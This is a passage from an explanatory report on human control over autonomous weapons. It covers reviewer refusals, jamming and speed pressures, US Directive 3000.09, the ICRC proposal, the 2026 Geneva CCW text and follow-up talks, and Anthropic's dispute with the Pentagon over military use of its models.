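Authority to refuse means little if a commander can take a rejected target to someone else. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects a certain bad target 90% of the time. If the commander may ask three reviewers in turn, the chance that at least one approves is 27%. A commander may sometimes have good reason to overrule a refusal, but he should have to do it under his own name and give his reasons. Reviewers also need to know that refusing won't harm their careers.

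Finally, reviewers need a manageable workload. If a person can concentrate on reviewing targets for four hours a day, an army needs 42 reviewers to give each of 1,000 targets a ten-minute review in one day. That seems a small number for a force able to attack 1,000 targets, so an army that says it can't spare them is choosing not to make the check a priority.

### Why jamming and speed work against approval

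An operator can't approve a strike by a drone that has lost its radio link. If jamming cuts the link on 40 flights out of 100, an army that requires approval up to the moment of impact loses those 40 drones or brings them home. It can avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which limits its range, or by letting software finish an attack that a person has already ordered, as many Ukrainian units do. Each lost drone makes it more tempting to take the next step and let the software choose the target.

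Blocking software has an advantage here because it can run on the drone itself. A pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack when a child walks up to the vehicle, but onboard software could, if engineers had trained it to recognise people close to the target. It would also abandon some good attacks, and units short of drones would want to switch it off.

Speed is a harder problem in air defence. In the Geneva talks of September 2026, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said that incoming threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. That is right for missiles, but few objects approaching a warship at that speed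 are likely to carry civilians. Targets on land can allow more time. A rocket launcher that drives away five minutes after firing leaves time for only a quick check, while a headquarters building leaves days.

If one army attacks within two minutes of finding an enemy gun and the other takes fifteen, the slower army will lose more guns. Its commanders will then be under pressure to drop the slowest step, which is often the human check.

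### The American directive

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which also supplied this report's definition of an autonomous weapon. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

The directive requires testing under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks that come too fast for a human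 to approve each response. The deputy secretary may also waive the review in an emergency.

The directive therefore requires both control and reliability but does not specify how much of either. It sets no maximum error rate and does not require a weapon to outperform soldiers. The Pentagon rewrote its targeting manual in April 2026, but Sari's 2026 working paper still cites the January 2023 version of the directive.

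### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes further than existing law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to ban every autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents a person. Weapons aimed at objects would be allowed only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus that soldiers used in the morning, which may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon.

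The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on the risk of mistakes. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. But the ban it proposes would apply to such a weapon even if it proved accurate in tests.

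For other weapons, the ICRC asks for predictability, reliability and human control. Its delegate told the Geneva group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Certifying a weapon and limiting its use beforehand could meet that standard.

### The text agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the expert group's September 2026 meeting, the draft before the group included a responsible chain of command, limits on the type of target, area, time and number of attacks, a guarantee that only a human could change the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The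 draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The group adopted a weaker version that Friday. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that the final text keeps the requirement of human control and judgement but drops all four of those terms, along with references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on the changes.

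The states kept a standard of control and removed the words that came closest to a standard of accuracy. Part of the idea of accuracy remains, because the chair told a later meeting that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But the text sets no acceptable error rate, so people could understand that a weapon errs 6% of the time and still use it.

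An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), also included a provision against states making or acquiring weapons they couldn't use lawfully, except small numbers for training and countermeasures. The chair removed it in September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

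The order of the words caused disagreement. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". States settled on "control and human judgment", which Israel preferred because the older phrase, "human judgment and control", might suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. On that view, a software limit on the weapon's range would also count as control.

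A few hours before the group adopted the report by consensus, Turkey's delegate said his country interprets the phrase as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control, according to the United Nations. Bangladesh had worried during the week that allowing "indirect" control would make the human role merely "remote or procedural". The public accounts of the text don't rule that out.

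The definition is stricter than the rest. The chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself would presumably be covered even if its maker calls that a backup mode.

### Two more years

The treaty's parties met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The UN General Assembly had earlier urged them to finish it "with a view to future negotiations", and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Anews reported that the experts will also recommend whether the accord should be binding.

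About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's delegate had already said at a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, that existing law was enough, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

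Some observers told Reuters that states should consider negotiating elsewhere because one country can block a decision. Campaigners against landmines got a ban that way in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind mostly countries that don't build them.

The November decision sets no standard of accuracy or control. For now, the binding rules are the existing ones on distinction, proportionality and precautions. None of them requires a person to approve each strike, and neither does the American directive or the Geneva text.

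### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its models. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 bans weapons that select their own targets, so "any lawful use" could have included them.

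Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to run them. He wrote that such weapons might still prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. He added that the weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. The lack of oversight and safeguards is a problem of control, but like unreliability, it could be solved. He objected to mass surveillance, by contrast, as incompatible with democratic values.

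Heller could accept most of Amodei's position on weapons, but Asaro couldn't, because it would let a machine decide once the machine was good enough. Amodei didn't say how good it would have to be.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that work without human involvement, but that a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations its software may support. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The two sides' stated aims on autonomous weapons were close, and they fought mostly over who should decide how the military could use the software.

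The missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement. His restriction wouldn't have applied to that strike, whatever part Claude played in it, because people had approved the target.
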